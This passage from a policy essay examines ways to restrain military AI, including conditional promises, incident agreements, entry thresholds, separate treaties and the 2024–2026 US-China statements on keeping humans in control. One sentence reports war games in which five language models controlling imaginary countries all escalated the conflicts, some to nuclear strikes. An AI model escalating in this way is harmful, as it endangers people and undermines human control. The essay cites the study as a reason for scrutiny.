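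The gas precedent is hard to apply to military AI. An army can decline to use gas against one enemy and use it against another, and it could vary its rules on human approval of strikes in the same way. But it can't easily test its software carefully for one enemy and carelessly for another. Conditions tied to a particular rival therefore suit promises about how AI is used better than promises about how it is developed.

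A strike that no human approved is also harder to identify than a gas attack, because it looks like any other strike. A government could abandon its promise over a suspicion that it could neither prove nor dismiss. To reduce that danger, states could tie the condition to something public, such as a rival's published doctrine, and require an announcement and a waiting period before anyone loosened a rule. They would also need a way to restore the rules afterwards. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 provide one, since their parties are bound towards a non-party in the same war if it accepts and applies the Conventions.

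REAIM's endorsers could adopt that formula without the leading states by promising to keep human approval of strikes against any army that did the same, whether or not its government had endorsed any commitment. This would give Washington and Beijing a reason to show restraint without joining. But each endorser would have to judge its enemy's conduct for itself, a weakness that the conditional promises in Anthropic's safety policy share.

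### Designs that do not need the leading states

Confidence-building measures require the least of states. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, describes them as steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent unintended war, generally through transparency, notification and monitoring. Knowing what others are actually doing could ease the fear that leads armies to skip tests.

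One candidate is an agreement on incidents between autonomous vessels, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Greece and Turkey, which have long confronted each other in the Aegean and have both endorsed the Pathways, could sign one now. Their navies would give up some freedom of manoeuvre but no weapons. The agreement would restrain a commander or a machine from starting a clash by mistake, but not a government that wanted one. It also would not cover encounters between American and Chinese ships in the South China Sea, where a mistake could do far more damage.

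Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to carry on with REAIM as a whole. They would always invite the United States and China but would not worry about how much either took part. Armies are already adopting AI under a patchwork of policies, or none, and mostly want to learn how to use it safely. Sharing that knowledge, like Schelling's lighthouse, does not depend on everyone taking part. The hosts would pay for the meetings, and only the armies that chose to come would be restrained.

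A coalition that bought weapons together could also influence manufacturers outside it. If European governments required test records from every supplier, an American manufacturer that wanted their contracts would have to provide them, regardless of which commitments Washington endorsed. The buyers would face higher prices and later deliveries, and the states nearest Russia would be the least willing to wait.

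Countries are already forming groups on AI in general without one or both of the leading states. In September 2026, Finland and Norway launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 first signatories included leaders from Estonia and Latvia, neither of which endorsed the Pathways, but none from the United States or China, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In July, 29 countries, including Russia, had signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

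Entry thresholds address the fear of going first by making a state's promise take effect only when enough others have signed. In the five-state example, A, B, C and D had all abandoned restraint, and none would return to it alone, even after A's government changed its mind. If a treaty took effect only once states with 90 percent of total capability had joined, each of the four could sign safely, because it would be bound only when all of them were.

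By the same arithmetic, a threshold that high cannot be met without A and B, the two strongest states, and a lower one leaves members exposed to any state that stays out. If the exposure cost is 10 and A stays out, B, C and D would not join. If the exposure cost is 2, all four weaker states would be willing to join, and a threshold of 60 percent would let them start together. Entry thresholds therefore help states that would benefit from joint restraint but are waiting for each other. They don't help a state that would be in danger even after everyone else had joined. It also matters which states must join, as the long wait for the nuclear test ban treaty to take effect shows.

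A separate treaty would avoid the CCW's consensus rule, which lets any state block an agreement. After CCW states agreed to only modest limits on mines in 1996, supporters of a ban negotiated a separate treaty. The UN General Assembly can also adopt a treaty by majority vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and the Assembly adopted it by vote five days later. China abstained but joined in 2020, so a leading state can join later. The strongest states are less likely to join a treaty that bans what they value most. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

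A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably fall between those two. Supporters such as Austria, Brazil and Mexico would give up little, while states such as Ukraine, Poland or South Korea would give up much more. Some such states would stay out or leave if a war came closer, as happened with the landmine treaty. The only pressure on states outside the treaty would be stigma, which takes years to build. Many of the 163 states that voted in October for negotiations on an instrument may also prefer to wait for the CCW's experts, whose mandate runs to 2028.

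### Promises between the leading states

The main source of exposure is what the United States, China and Russia do, and none of these designs removes it. A promise between two of them might therefore protect others more than a long text that neither has endorsed. Lamberth and Scharre think that if Washington and Beijing took the lead, they could shape what everyone else expects of military AI.

The United States and China have once put a shared commitment on military AI in writing. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' accounts of the meeting included this. The promise requires almost no sacrifice, so it has a good chance of lasting.

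The promise is weak because it leaves out so much. A president could keep it and still rely on software to judge whether missiles were on their way, with only minutes to question the answer. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting its forces uses AI to interpret incoming information, and one of its five lines of work is to bring in nuclear command and control, as Fujimoto and Benz explain. They also cite war games in which researchers gave five language models control of imaginary countries. All five models escalated the conflicts, and a few of their choices were nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, and simulations differ from real military command, but the results are a reason to ask what information the human in control is getting.

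Neither government seems to have renounced the 2024 statement, though its standing under President Trump is unclear. In September 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These are confidence-building measures between the two states that need them most. But Trump ruled out slowing down or sharing more about AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." His reason illustrates the security problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

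On 19 November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, but the wording is looser. An officer who orders the launch of a thousand autonomous drones is a human involved in the decision, so the Pentagon could comply without changing anything.

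The US-China agreement on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how it would work. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The same week in Geneva, American diplomats opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

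An unwritten promise is easy to keep because nobody can say what would break it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they put in writing even the 2024 statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, it would be the first text on military AI that both governments had backed since Trump returned to office. If REAIM holds another summit, its hosts could then put that statement back into their own text.
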